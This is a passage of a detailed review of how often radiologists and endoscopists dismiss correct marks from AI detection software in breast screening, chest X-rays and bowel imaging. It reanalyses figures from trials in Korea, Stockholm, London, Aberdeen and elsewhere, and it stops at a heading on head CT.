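A single radiologist reads each screening mammogram in South Korea, so no second reader can catch a cancer if the first dismisses the mark on it. Chang, Ryu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, followed 24,543 women screened there in 2021 and 2022. A breast radiologist with more than ten years' experience first recorded a verdict without AI. The software then automatically displayed its result, with a mark and a score for any breast that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the radiologist gave a second verdict.

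The radiologists found 123 cancers before seeing the AI's result and 140 after it. Recalls rose from 1,100 to 1,113, so false recalls fell from 977 to 973. The software alone would have recalled 1,535 women, including at least 435 the radiologists had first judged normal. The radiologists picked out 17 more cancers while rejecting nearly all of the false marks. A less careful first reading may explain part of this improvement, as in the before-and-after studies of older CAD.

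The software correctly marked 128 of the 140 cancers, and the radiologists recalled all 140, so they dismissed none of those marks. Chang and colleagues mention 148 confirmed cancers in all, but their results do not show whether the software had marked the other eight. The radiologists would have dismissed 8 of 25 potentially helpful marks (32%) if it had marked all eight correctly, and none if it had not marked any of them.

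Even the 32% may be too low. The team looked for cancers among women who had further tests at the hospitals that handled recalls, so it could have missed cancers found elsewhere in women who were not recalled. Eight missed cancers among 24,543 women is 0.3 per 1,000, compared with the American rate of 0.8 used earlier. At that rate, there would be about 20 missed cancers. If all of them had a correct mark, the radiologists would have dismissed correct marks on 20 of 37 cancers, or 54%.

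Another experiment in the same study allows a firmer estimate. General radiologists, who do not specialize in breast imaging, read the same mammograms without affecting the women's care. They found 95 of the 140 cancers alone and 120 with AI. The software had correctly marked 128, so they must have dismissed at least 8 correct marks. They still missed 20 cancers, so they dismissed at most 20. If marks led them to the 25 extra cancers, they dismissed 24% to 44% of the marks that could have helped. Their recalls rose from 1,548 to 1,690, so they accepted more false marks than the specialists did. The 140 cancers exclude any that the specialists missed even with AI, and the general radiologists would probably have dismissed a larger share of the marks on those.

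### Marks available throughout the reading

Of these four studies, only the American one by Ambinder and colleagues checked whether the software had marked the cancers that readers missed. As described earlier, its readers dismissed three of 175 correct marks, but the study had no comparison group without AI.

Its results show a limit of the German design. Only one of the 18 missed cancers had an elevated score, the software's highest category, and in that examination the mark was in the wrong part of the breast. All three dismissed correct marks had intermediate scores, so an alert shown only for the highest scores would not have pointed to any of them. A safety net reduces rejections partly by not showing the weaker marks, and the cancers under those marks still go unrecalled.

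### What the dismissals may have cost

In all four studies, readers dismissed most of what the software flagged in examinations they had judged normal or would have judged normal. Detection still rose in the three studies that could measure it. The dismissals also partly explain why recall rates stayed level. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled six studies and found a recall rate 5% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 19% lower to 12% higher. Recall rose in some programmes and fell in others. The researchers attribute the differences to where each programme sets its threshold and how it resolves disagreements, rather than to the software itself.

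Most of the dismissed flags must have been false. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening* drew on 129,385 old examinations, including 947 with a screen-detected or interval cancer. The top 5% of scores covers about 6,470 examinations. Even if all 947 were among them, at least 85% of these high scores would have gone to women with no cancer diagnosed at that screen or before the next one. Van Winkel and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), point out that some of those false alarms would count as correct with longer follow-up.

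A correct alert may also mark a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Of the 204 cancers found through PRAIM's safety net, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 19% of the other cancers in the AI group. Some of these early cancers never become invasive, and finding them can lead to unnecessary surgery. A radiologist who rejected an alert on such a cancer would have spared the woman that surgery, but could not have known at the time that the cancer was harmless.

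Eisemann and colleagues suggest using the rejected alerts to study this problem, since they mark suspicious spots that nobody treated. Follow-up would show how many of these spots became interval or next-round cancers, but it would reveal less about the harmless ones, because without a biopsy a cancer that never grows looks the same as a false mark.

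## AI flags judged by a panel

Some programmes and trials, unlike the German safety net, count the software as a reader, and a panel judges its flags as it would a human reader's.

Panel members often have no earlier verdict of their own to defend, although the original readers take part in some programmes. They know that at least one radiologist, or two if the software is a third reader, may have looked at the mammogram and found nothing, which lowers the odds that a flag from the software alone is correct. Panels also judge flags from human readers, so researchers can compare how panels treat the two kinds of flag.

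Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with Google's software at five British services would cut initial readings by 46% but raise arbitration reads by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

### The Stockholm trial

The ScreenTrustCAD trial ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and an examination went to a consensus discussion if any of the three found it suspicious. In the trial's first results, one radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the software in routine screening.

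In March 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, reported what the panel did with each kind of flag.

| Who flagged the examination | Discussed | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
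| One radiologist and the software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only a radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the software had. But the recalls flagged only by the software were more than six times as likely to find cancer. One of these was for a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram the software scored at 73 out of 100 and neither radiologist flagged. She had a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. The difference was smaller for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of software-flagged recalls and 3% of radiologist-flagged ones, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

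The 22% yield does not show that the panel dismissed many cancers, because a panel that recalls only the most alarming cases will have a high yield however many cancers it misses. If software flags 1,000 women and a panel recalls ten, five of whom have cancer, the yield is 50% whether none or 40 of the other 990 have cancer. In Stockholm, the panel did not recall 1,800 of the women whom only the software had flagged, and the yield does not show how many of them had cancer.

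Only 3.4% of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag were found to have cancer, so the panel must have recalled some women whose chance of cancer was even lower. The averages don't show whether the panel was just as lenient with the software's flags but found most of them easy to reject, or whether it demanded much stronger evidence for them.

The examinations with two flags give better evidence that the panel undervalued the software. Among the 632 women flagged by one radiologist and the software, the panel's recalls found 61 cancers, or almost 10%. Among the 629 flagged by both radiologists, the panel's recalls found nine, or 1.4%. The two groups would have had the same cancer rate only if about 52 of the 269 women the panel dismissed in the second group had cancer. That is nearly one in five, which is hard to believe. Agreement from the software was therefore a much stronger sign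 of cancer than agreement from a second radiologist, but the panel recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by one radiologist and the software.

Dembrower's team suggests that radiologists rely less on the software than on a colleague. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes their caution that the software may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing wrong may dismiss a flag regardless of its source. The title of an accompanying editorial by Grimm (2025), *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, overstates the data. In the passage AuntMinnie quotes, Grimm says that longer follow-up is still needed to measure the false negatives.

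The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed, but that analysis does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. Other studies allow a rough estimate. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about 97 of the Stockholm women would have an interval cancer within two years. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's software flagged a quarter of interval cancers at a threshold that flagged 6.5% of all women. Lunit's software flagged 5.5% of women in Stockholm. If it also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, the panel would have dismissed flags on about 24 of them.

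If that guess is right, the panel dismissed about as many cancers flagged by the software as the 19 it found. But even if all 24 interval cancers were among the 1,800 dismissed women, only 1.3% of those women had one. Recalling all 1,800 would then have caused about 74 false recalls for each extra cancer found, at least twice as many as the Dutch radiologists described earlier would accept. Counting cancers found at the next screening round would lower that ratio.

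### Two London centres

In the Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) study, Google worked with the British screening service. Kelly's team tested the AI software alone, and Warren and colleagues tested what panels did with its flags. The study selected 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016, and included 45,602. Most of the others were excluded because the software could not process their mammograms. The researchers knew what the original readers had decided and which women had cancer within 39 months.

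The researchers compared two ways of running the programme, one using both original readers' verdicts and the other replacing the second reader's verdict with the software's. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 examinations across the two arms, without affecting the women's care. They had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed both the software's decision and the true outcome.

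The table gives the number of women flagged by at least one reader and the number recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, so those for women without cancer are approximate.

| Women | Two human readers: flagged | Recalled | One human reader and AI: flagged | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
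| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,570 | 5,300 | 1,440 |

The AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm before arbitration, but nine more after it. The AI arm's sensitivity fell from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for next-round cancers. Warren's team concluded that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection. Kelly and colleagues had estimated, without a panel, that the same replacement could raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%. With panels, the gain was about 3% and could have been due to chance.

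The panels' main job was to remove false flags, and they removed nearly three-quarters of those in the AI arm. That arm ended with slightly fewer false recalls than the human arm. The panels also kept almost all the cancers that the original programme had found, but these were easy cases because human readers and a human panel had already recalled all the women who had them.

### How often the panels overruled the software

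The panels overruled the software's flag in 93 women with cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

The paper gives no dismissal rate for the interval and next-round cancers, but its rounded figures allow an estimate. The software alone had flagged 27% of the 136 interval cancers and 29% of the 235 next-round cancers, or about 105 women. The panels overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%. Among women without cancer, they overruled 2,307 of 3,124 flags (73.8%).

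The panels were therefore no more likely to accept the software's flag when the woman had one of these later cancers than when she had none. Their second look had a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it added no useful information. With only 105 women, the true ratio could be from about 0.6 to 1.25, but even at 1.25 the panels would be barely better than chance at picking out these cancers. By contrast, they overruled only about 4% of the software's flags on cancers found at the original screen.

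Distrust of AI can't fully explain why panels overruled these flags. When both original readers were human, the panels overruled 59% of the flagged interval and next-round cancers and 60% of the flagged women without cancer. When AI was one of the readers, the shares were 75% and 73%. Panels overruled more flags in the AI arm, but in both arms they dismissed future cancers about as often as false alarms. This would be expected if most of the later cancers looked harmless or were not visible at screening.

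Some of the panels' extra harshness toward AI flags was also justified. The AI arm had about 1,400 more false flags than the human arm, so panels that accepted the same share of false flags in both arms would have recalled many more healthy women in the AI arm.

### What the panels saw in the overruled cases

Independent readers had outlined the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women, and the researchers compared these outlines with the software's boxes.

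| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other marks | 24 |
| The cancer, with marks elsewhere too | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

The panels therefore dismissed at least one correct mark in 48 women (57%). In the other 36, every mark they rejected was in the wrong place. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), a Google account of the study, describes all 93 decisions as mistakes by the panels. That description is too strong for those 36 women. It is also uncertain how many of the 48 had a correct mark on anything that would have justified recall. In the Norwegian review by Moshina and colleagues, many interval cancers showed nothing that warranted recall.

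The software had marked the cancer itself in 16% of interval cancers and 15% of next-round cancers, or about 57 women. The panels overruled the flags for between 35 and 48 of these women, depending on how many of the 13 cancers from the original screen also had a correct mark. They therefore dismissed roughly 60% to 85% of the correct marks on later cancers. The 71% from Chicago falls within that range, although the first human reader had also flagged some of the London cancers.

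Warren and colleagues looked for reasons the panels might have overruled correct flags. False marks may have distracted the panels or made the software look unreliable. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. But this comparison is partly circular, because in 36 of the 84 women every mark was false, and the panels had good reason to overrule those flags. False marks also can't explain why the panels overruled the flags for the 24 women in whom the software had marked only the cancer.

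Earlier mammograms may also have reassured the panels, since the readers knew that the software had not looked at them. Such images were available for 75% of the overruled cancer cases. That share is not unusually high for AI flags, because about 86% of the women in the companion study had been screened before, and the software's recall rate was similar for women at their first screen (7.1%) and women overall (6.5%). The share was about 50% among all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, but this is a misleading baseline because human readers flag so many women at their first screen, when there are no earlier images to compare. In the companion study, the first human reader wanted to recall 11.8% of women at their first screen and 5.5% of women overall.

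The readers' own answers are only slightly better evidence. They said that earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cancer cases that had such images, compared with 60% of all cases with earlier images in the AI arm. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Earlier images clearly influence panels, but these figures do not show that the images mislead panels more often when the woman has cancer.

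At the end of the study, 21 of the 22 readers answered a survey about trust. One did not trust the software's information at all, 15 trusted it somewhat, four moderately and one very much. Twelve thought it marked too many calcifications, and twelve thought it unreliable when there were earlier images. The pairs were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancer cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The 87% figure adds little, because a pair that has just rejected a flag will usually be dissatisfied with it. The survey came after the decisions, so low trust could have led readers to dismiss flags, but seeing thousands of false flags could also have lowered their trust.

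Warren's team proposes showing a confidence score and the suspected type of lesion beside each box, having the software use earlier images, and telling readers how past flags turned out. This feedback could include wrongly dismissed flags, which panels otherwise seldom hear about. These changes would not help much with cancers that were not visible at screening.

### Another look at mammograms passed as normal

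Some services leave double reading unchanged and use the software only afterwards. If the readers have decided against recall but the software flags the mammogram, another person or a panel reviews it.

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen covered 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the AI software, Mia from the British company Kheiron, disagreed with the routine decision in 1,345 cases. Two or three people then reviewed each of these cases with the software's marks and recalled 55 women (4.1%), 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high grade.

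Four of these 11 women had already been through routine arbitration, which had decided against recall. The software's flags prompted another review, and this time the reviewers accepted them. A panel's dismissal therefore need not be final, although it is unclear whether the decisions changed because of the marks, the different reviewers or the extra review.

GEMINI is unusual because the reviewers recorded their reasons for each dismissal:

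| Main reason for not recalling | Share of 1,290 dismissals |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the last mammogram | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

The reviewers usually saw what the software had marked, or at least recognized the area, and decided that it was harmless. They rarely said that nothing was there. Making the marks easier to notice would probably have changed few of these decisions, because they were about how to interpret a finding.

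The reviews were also quick, with about 63% taking 30 seconds or less. Reviewers recalled only 0.8% of the women whose reviews were that short, compared with 5.3% after 30 to 60 seconds and 16.7% after one to two minutes. Longer reviews probably reflect harder cases more than greater care. Still, three of the seven women recalled within 30 seconds had cancer, so some cancers were obvious on a second look.

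*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test of the same approach in Hungary. One senior radiologist at a single site first reviewed 396 mammograms that two readers had passed and Mia had flagged. The radiologist recalled six women, and all six had cancer. A yield this high may mean that the radiologist recalled only the clearest cases and missed other cancers.

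When four Hungarian sites adopted the system for daily use, one of three experienced radiologists reviewed each flag. The radiologists recalled 48 of the 1,186 flagged women (4.0%), and 11 of those recalled had cancer. The researchers calculated that a stricter threshold would have cut the flags to 457 while missing only one of those 11 cancers. Most of the flags the radiologists rejected were therefore ones the software rated as less suspicious. Even at the stricter threshold, the radiologists would have dismissed about 95% of the flags.

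AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that readers in a British evaluation in Derby and Burton reviewed 1,135 examinations that only the software had flagged. They recalled one woman, and tests found no cancer. If these flags had yielded cancers at the same rate as those in Aberdeen, the readers would have found about nine, so chance is not a plausible explanation for finding none.

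The Derby team concluded that the software was inferior to its readers. The software missed eight of the 91 cancers found during the evaluation, and its recall rate of 13.6% was far above the readers' 3.2%. But the team relied on those same readers to decide whether the software's extra flags were false, so any correct marks they dismissed would count against the software. Routine screening found cancer at almost the same rate in Derby and Aberdeen, about 9.5 and 9.7 per 1,000 women. The reviewers in Derby may have been too strict, or the software may have been worse. Only follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed could show which explanation is right.

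### How the programmes compare

In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, adding Transpara as a third reader sent 861 more women to the consensus conference, led to 149 more recalls and found ten more cancers.

| Programme | Flags from the software alone | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Germany, third reader | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |
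| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Hungary, daily use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 9 |
| Derby and Burton | 1,135 | 1 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 |

All the programmes except Derby found about one cancer per 100 flags. The German panel recalled women at about four times the rate of the panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the stricter panels were dismissing many cancers that further tests could have found, the German panel should have found noticeably more. The small difference suggests that they were not dismissing many, but this evidence is weak because the software, thresholds and women also differed. The German figure is also based on only ten cancers, so the true figure could be as high as 2.1 per 100 flags.

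The harm from a dismissal also depends on the cancer. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were hormone-sensitive and slow-growing, and Lehnen's team says some might never have caused harm. In Kelly's study, by contrast, one reader combined with Google's software picked up 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and the researchers classed 215 of them as high risk. That count was taken before arbitration, and some of those flags were not on the cancer itself.

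*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports on ASSURE, a study of an American programme that covered 208,891 tomosynthesis examinations at 109 sites. A single radiologist read each examination with marks and a suspicion category from DeepHealth's software. If the radiologist decided against recall but the software rated the examination above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviewed it. If the specialist agreed with the software, they discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

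The specialist may therefore dismiss a correct flag, or accept it and then fail to persuade the radiologist who has already called the mammogram normal. But the radiologist may find a respected colleague more persuasive than a box on a screen. The study doesn't report how often either person dismissed a flag.

Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations, and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, compared with an earlier period without this system. The specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations. The higher recall rate is equivalent to about 1,250 additional women recalled, so if the reviews caused the whole increase, about 7% of reviews led to a recall and more than 90% ended in dismissal. This is a rough estimate, because the marks shown during the first reading may also have added or prevented recalls. Louis and colleagues, most of whom work for DeepHealth, could not separate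 the effects of the marks and the reviews, and they did not have enough follow-up to count interval cancers.

The other additional-review studies also lack follow-up. The last women in GEMINI passed the three-year mark in October 2026, and de Vries and colleagues plan to track their interval cancers through the service's normal audit. Until such results are available, the London study is the only one of these that can show how many women with dismissed flags had cancer.

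### Recall without arbitration

If panels dismiss correct flags, one solution is to recall some women based on the software's result alone. Warren and colleagues mention this option for examinations where the software's confidence is very high.

In the London study, recalling every woman whose AI flag the panels overruled would have added about 2,400 recalls and raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. If the tests had found all 93 cancers, there would have been 25 false recalls for each cancer, a ratio the Dutch radiologists might accept. There would have been nearly 50 false recalls per cancer if the tests had found only the 48 that the software was known to have marked correctly. Some of those 48 might have been too small to find up to three years before diagnosis.

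A very high threshold would limit false recalls, but also the benefit. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the most suspicious 1% of examinations included only 8.1% of the interval cancers. Recalling all the women in this group could therefore prevent at most one interval cancer in 12. By the counts given earlier, it would mean roughly 43 false recalls for each interval cancer, although counting next-round cancers would again improve the ratio.

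MASAI's instruction on extra-high-risk examinations still let radiologists dismiss a flag. Direct recall would remove that choice, even when a radiologist can see that the software has marked a scar or a calcified blood vessel.

British services would have to change their rules and computer systems to introduce direct recall. The national programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues note that its software prompts users for a reason for each recall, which Google's system does not provide.

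Warren's team also mentions offering some women earlier follow-up or additional imaging. A woman whose flag the panel had dismissed could have another mammogram after one year instead of three. She would avoid an immediate recall, and if the panel was wrong, doctors might find the cancer up to two years sooner. But at the London rates, about 25 of every 26 of these women would have no cancer diagnosed within 39 months, and each would need an extra examination.

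## Correct marks dismissed in chest, bowel and emergency imaging

In breast screening, cancer is rare, nearly all marks are false, and years can pass before anyone learns that a dismissal was wrong. Other kinds of imaging share only some of these conditions, so they help show which ones lead readers to dismiss correct marks.

### Lung cancer on chest X-rays

The closest counterpart to the Chicago experiment is one that Bartjan de Hoop and colleagues published in 2010, which De Boo (2012) includes in *Advances in digital chest radiography*. It used chest X-rays of people in a lung cancer screening trial. CT scans, which show small tumours far better than X-rays do, had found 49 cancers in 46 of these people, and tissue tests had confirmed each one. Another 65 had no nodules larger than 5 millimetres on CT. The researchers left out any cancer they could not see on the X-ray even when they knew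 where to look.

Two radiologists and four residents (doctors training in radiology) noted every suspicious spot, then saw the CAD marks and revised their answers. CAD marked 30 of the 49 cancers and made 2.4 false marks per X-ray. Counted across the six readers, there were 59 correct marks on cancers that the reader had missed, and the readers rejected 47 of them (80%). The radiologists rejected 11 of 12 and the residents 36 of 47, but 12 marks are too few to show that experience makes readers more dismissive. One of the cancers, in a 2010 example image, was found by both radiologists without help, but none of the four residents reported it, even after CAD circled it.

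The 80%, like the 71% from Chicago, is a share of the correct marks on cancers the readers had not already found. The same 47 marks are 26% of all 180 correct marks, which include those on cancers the readers had already found.

De Hoop's team concluded that readers couldn't tell correct marks from false ones well enough. The readers do seem to have told them apart to some extent, since they accepted 20% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed but less than 4% of the false marks (54 of roughly 1,500). In the bell-curve model used earlier, that corresponds to a 75% chance that a cancer looks more suspicious than a harmless spot, about the same as for the weakest reader in that model. The odds that a mark was correct were about 1 to 25, almost the same as in Chicago, so with the same 3% threshold these readers should also have accepted more than half of the correct marks. They accepted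 a fifth, although they could have recorded a spot at the lowest of four levels of suspicion. They seem to have both discriminated poorly and applied a strict criterion.

The readers also withdrew 117 of their own findings because CAD had not marked them, and 11 of these were cancers. This almost offset the 12 cancers they gained with CAD, so their average sensitivity was 54% both with and without it. If they had accepted every correct mark and withdrawn nothing, their average sensitivity would have been 74%.

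Studies that ran CAD on old X-rays suggest how many cancers could be missed through such dismissals. In *Use of a Computer-aided Detection System to Detect Missed Lung Cancer* (White, Flukinger and colleagues, 2009), CAD marked the cancer in 46 of 89 patients whose radiologists had overlooked it. *Lung Cancers Missed on Chest Radiographs* (Li, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008) reports correct marks on 12 of 34 missed cancers. If the original readers had seen these marks and rejected 80% of them, CAD would have helped them find only 7% to 10% of the missed cancers.

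Many of those rejections would be hard to justify. Two radiologists judged that 10 of Li's 12 marked cancers would probably have led to follow-up if someone had noticed them. That is a much larger share than in Koch's mammogram study, partly because Li's study included only cancers that were apparent in retrospect.

### Feedback and faint nodules

Warren's team suggested telling mammography readers how past flags turned out. De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012) had already tried something similar with chest X-rays in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. Five residents and one radiologist read 140 X-rays, 56 of which showed a single nodule confirmed by CT. After every 35 X-rays, a researcher went through each case with the reader, showing which marks were correct and how the reader had responded to them.

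The readers dismissed 16 correct marks in the first half of the experiment and 16 in the second. Feedback therefore made no apparent difference, though 140 X-rays may be too few to learn from. The 32 dismissals were 17% of all correct marks, a total that includes marks on nodules the readers had already seen. The table breaks the dismissals down by how visible the nodule was, with the number of marks calculated from the paper's percentages.

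| Visibility of the nodule | Correct marks shown | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 102 | 0 |
| Moderate | 42 | 7 (17%) |
| Low | about 36 | 16 (about 44%) |
| Very low | 12 | 9 (75%) |

The same six readers saw all these marks from the same software, so general distrust of CAD can't explain why the rate rises from zero to 75%. The total of 32 dismissals is slightly uncertain because the paper's list of dismissals for each reader adds up to only 16. The figures in that list match the totals for accepted false marks, so it may be mislabeled.

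A cancer probability score may help readers more than feedback. De Hoop's team describes an experiment by Shiraishi and colleagues in which readers also often rejected correct marks on lung cancers they had missed. Most of the improvement came from another function of the software, which estimated the probability of cancer at places the readers had selected themselves. Hupse and colleagues found a similar benefit in mammography when readers could ask for a score.

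*The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* reports that radiographers using CAD to read screening CT scans missed 26% to 32% of the positive findings, judged against radiologists' reports. That range counts findings the software had marked together with any it had not, so it isn't a dismissal rate for correct marks.

### Polyps on CT scans of the bowel

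CT colonography uses a CT scan of the inflated bowel to look for polyps, growths on the bowel wall that can turn into cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Study reveals lesions most likely to be dismissed by VC CAD*, CAD alone often outperforms a radiologist who uses it as a second reader, because radiologists dismiss some of its correct marks.

In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers found 30.3% of polyps unaided and only about 7 percentage points more after seeing the CAD marks. Their specificity fell from 91% to 89%, a change that could be due to chance. The share of correct marks they dismissed depends on how many of the initially missed polyps CAD had marked. They dismissed about 60% of those marks if CAD had marked a quarter of the missed polyps, and about 80% if it had marked half.

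Eye tracking points to the same kind of decision error as in mammography. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues showed 42 radiologists 30 fly-through videos, half of them with CAD. Each video contained a polyp, and the radiologists often looked at small polyps without reporting them.

### Boxes on live video

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel and removes polyps on the spot. The main targets are adenomas, the most common type of polyp that can become cancer. AI software draws a box or circle around a suspected polyp on the live video. There is no unaided first reading to compare with, and a box may vanish before the endoscopist has time to judge it.

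The best count of dismissed marks comes from a laboratory study. In *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022) had 21 British endoscopists use a game controller to steer through 14 short clips of real colonoscopies. To imitate AI, an expert had circled a polyp in six clips and something harmless, such as bubbles or mucus, in the other eight. Pathology had confirmed all six polyps after their removal.

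The endoscopists called the circled polyp harmless in 14.1% of their answers. This figure includes both obvious and subtle polyps, so the nearest comparison is the 17% dismissal rate for all correct marks in the Amsterdam chest experiment. The endoscopists spent longer on clips they judged wrongly, with or without a polyp, than on those they judged correctly (an average of 27 seconds compared with 19).

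The experiment could overstate or understate how often endoscopists dismiss correct marks in practice. After clips with a subtle polyp, the endoscopists said that in a real procedure they would have inspected the area more closely about 90% of the time, and some would presumably have changed their minds. On the other hand, nearly half of the circles were correct, a far larger share than in a clinic. One nurse endoscopist commented, "I would worry when disregarding an area the AI has flagged", but such worries may fade after an endoscopist has seen thousands of false marks.

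There appears to be no public count of correct boxes dismissed in live procedures, and the usual definition of a false box makes them difficult to count. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) defines a false positive as a supposed polyp that the endoscopist would disagree with. By that definition, a correct box counts as false if the endoscopist dismisses it. Pathologists can't correct the error, because they examine only removed tissue. A trial by Wang and colleagues, which van Berkel's team describes, reported 48 consistent false alarms on this basis, and any polyps the endoscopists wrongly dismissed would be among them.

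An independent review of the video could solve this. Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025) did one for a different purpose in *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*. They ran three commercial systems on clips from 300 recorded colonoscopies, and experts who did not know which system had drawn a box decided whether it showed a polyp. The review also found polyps that the original endoscopists had missed. The same kind of review, applied to procedures performed with the software on, would reveal boxes that endoscopists had wrongly passed over, although some experts would disagree about the faintest cases.

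Some endoscopists may also recognize a small polyp but choose to leave it because they consider it unimportant. MDedge, a medical news site, reports this as one possible reason why AI did not improve detection in a study of community practice. The harm is probably small in most cases. Papachrysos and colleagues cite two studies of small polyps in which up to 6% progressed to advanced adenomas and none to cancer, but follow-up was too short to settle the question.

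### How endoscopists treat false boxes

Experience seems to change how endoscopists respond to polyp-detection software. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used it. Those early in their careers often responded to every box the software drew. Mid-career endoscopists had learned to ignore boxes they took to be false and to consult the software selectively. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it because they found the boxes distracting and thought few of them showed a polyp that mattered.

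These are the impressions of 13 people, and someone who ignores a box can't easily learn whether it was correct. The data also contain no dismissals from procedures in which the software was off. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where use was optional, endoscopists activated the software in only half of their procedures, according to MDedge, and 82% worried about false signals.

In a Korean study, *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether false boxes affect what endoscopists find. No mammography experiment had given readers time to work with two systems that differed mainly in their false marks, but this study came close to that design in ordinary colonoscopies. The same group of endoscopists used two systems, both of which had detected every polyp in a benchmark test. One drew false boxes on 3.2% of video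 frames and the other on 0.6%. Over a 7.6-minute inspection, that would be about 15 seconds of false boxes with the first system and 3 with the second.

| | No AI | Noisier system | Quieter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Endoscopists were 17% more likely to find an adenoma with the system that drew fewer false boxes than with the one that drew more (95% confidence interval 5% to 30%), after adjustment for age, sex and inspection time. Chung and colleagues suggest that frequent false boxes led endoscopists to overlook correct ones, consistent with the cry-wolf effect.

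Dismissal may not be the whole explanation. Among endoscopists who usually found adenomas in more than 40% of patients, the detection rate was 44.5% with the noisier system and 48.7% without AI. This drop could be due to chance. If it is real, the boxes must also have distracted endoscopists from polyps they would otherwise have noticed, because ignoring every box should leave them no worse off than having no software.

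The noisier system also produced ten times as many false boxes that lasted between a tenth of a second and a second, which is long enough to draw the eye but probably too short for a careful judgement. The study measured how many adenomas were found, not how many boxes were dismissed, so it can't separate the effects of distraction and distrust. It still provides better evidence than the mammography experiments that false marks reduce the benefit of correct ones.

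Commercial systems may be able to draw fewer false boxes. The six settings that Papachrysos and colleagues tested drew boxes on 1.2% to 5.6% of normal frames. All six rates were higher than that of the quieter Korean system, though it was tested on different videos. The most sensitive settings also drew the most false boxes.

### Bleeding on head CT

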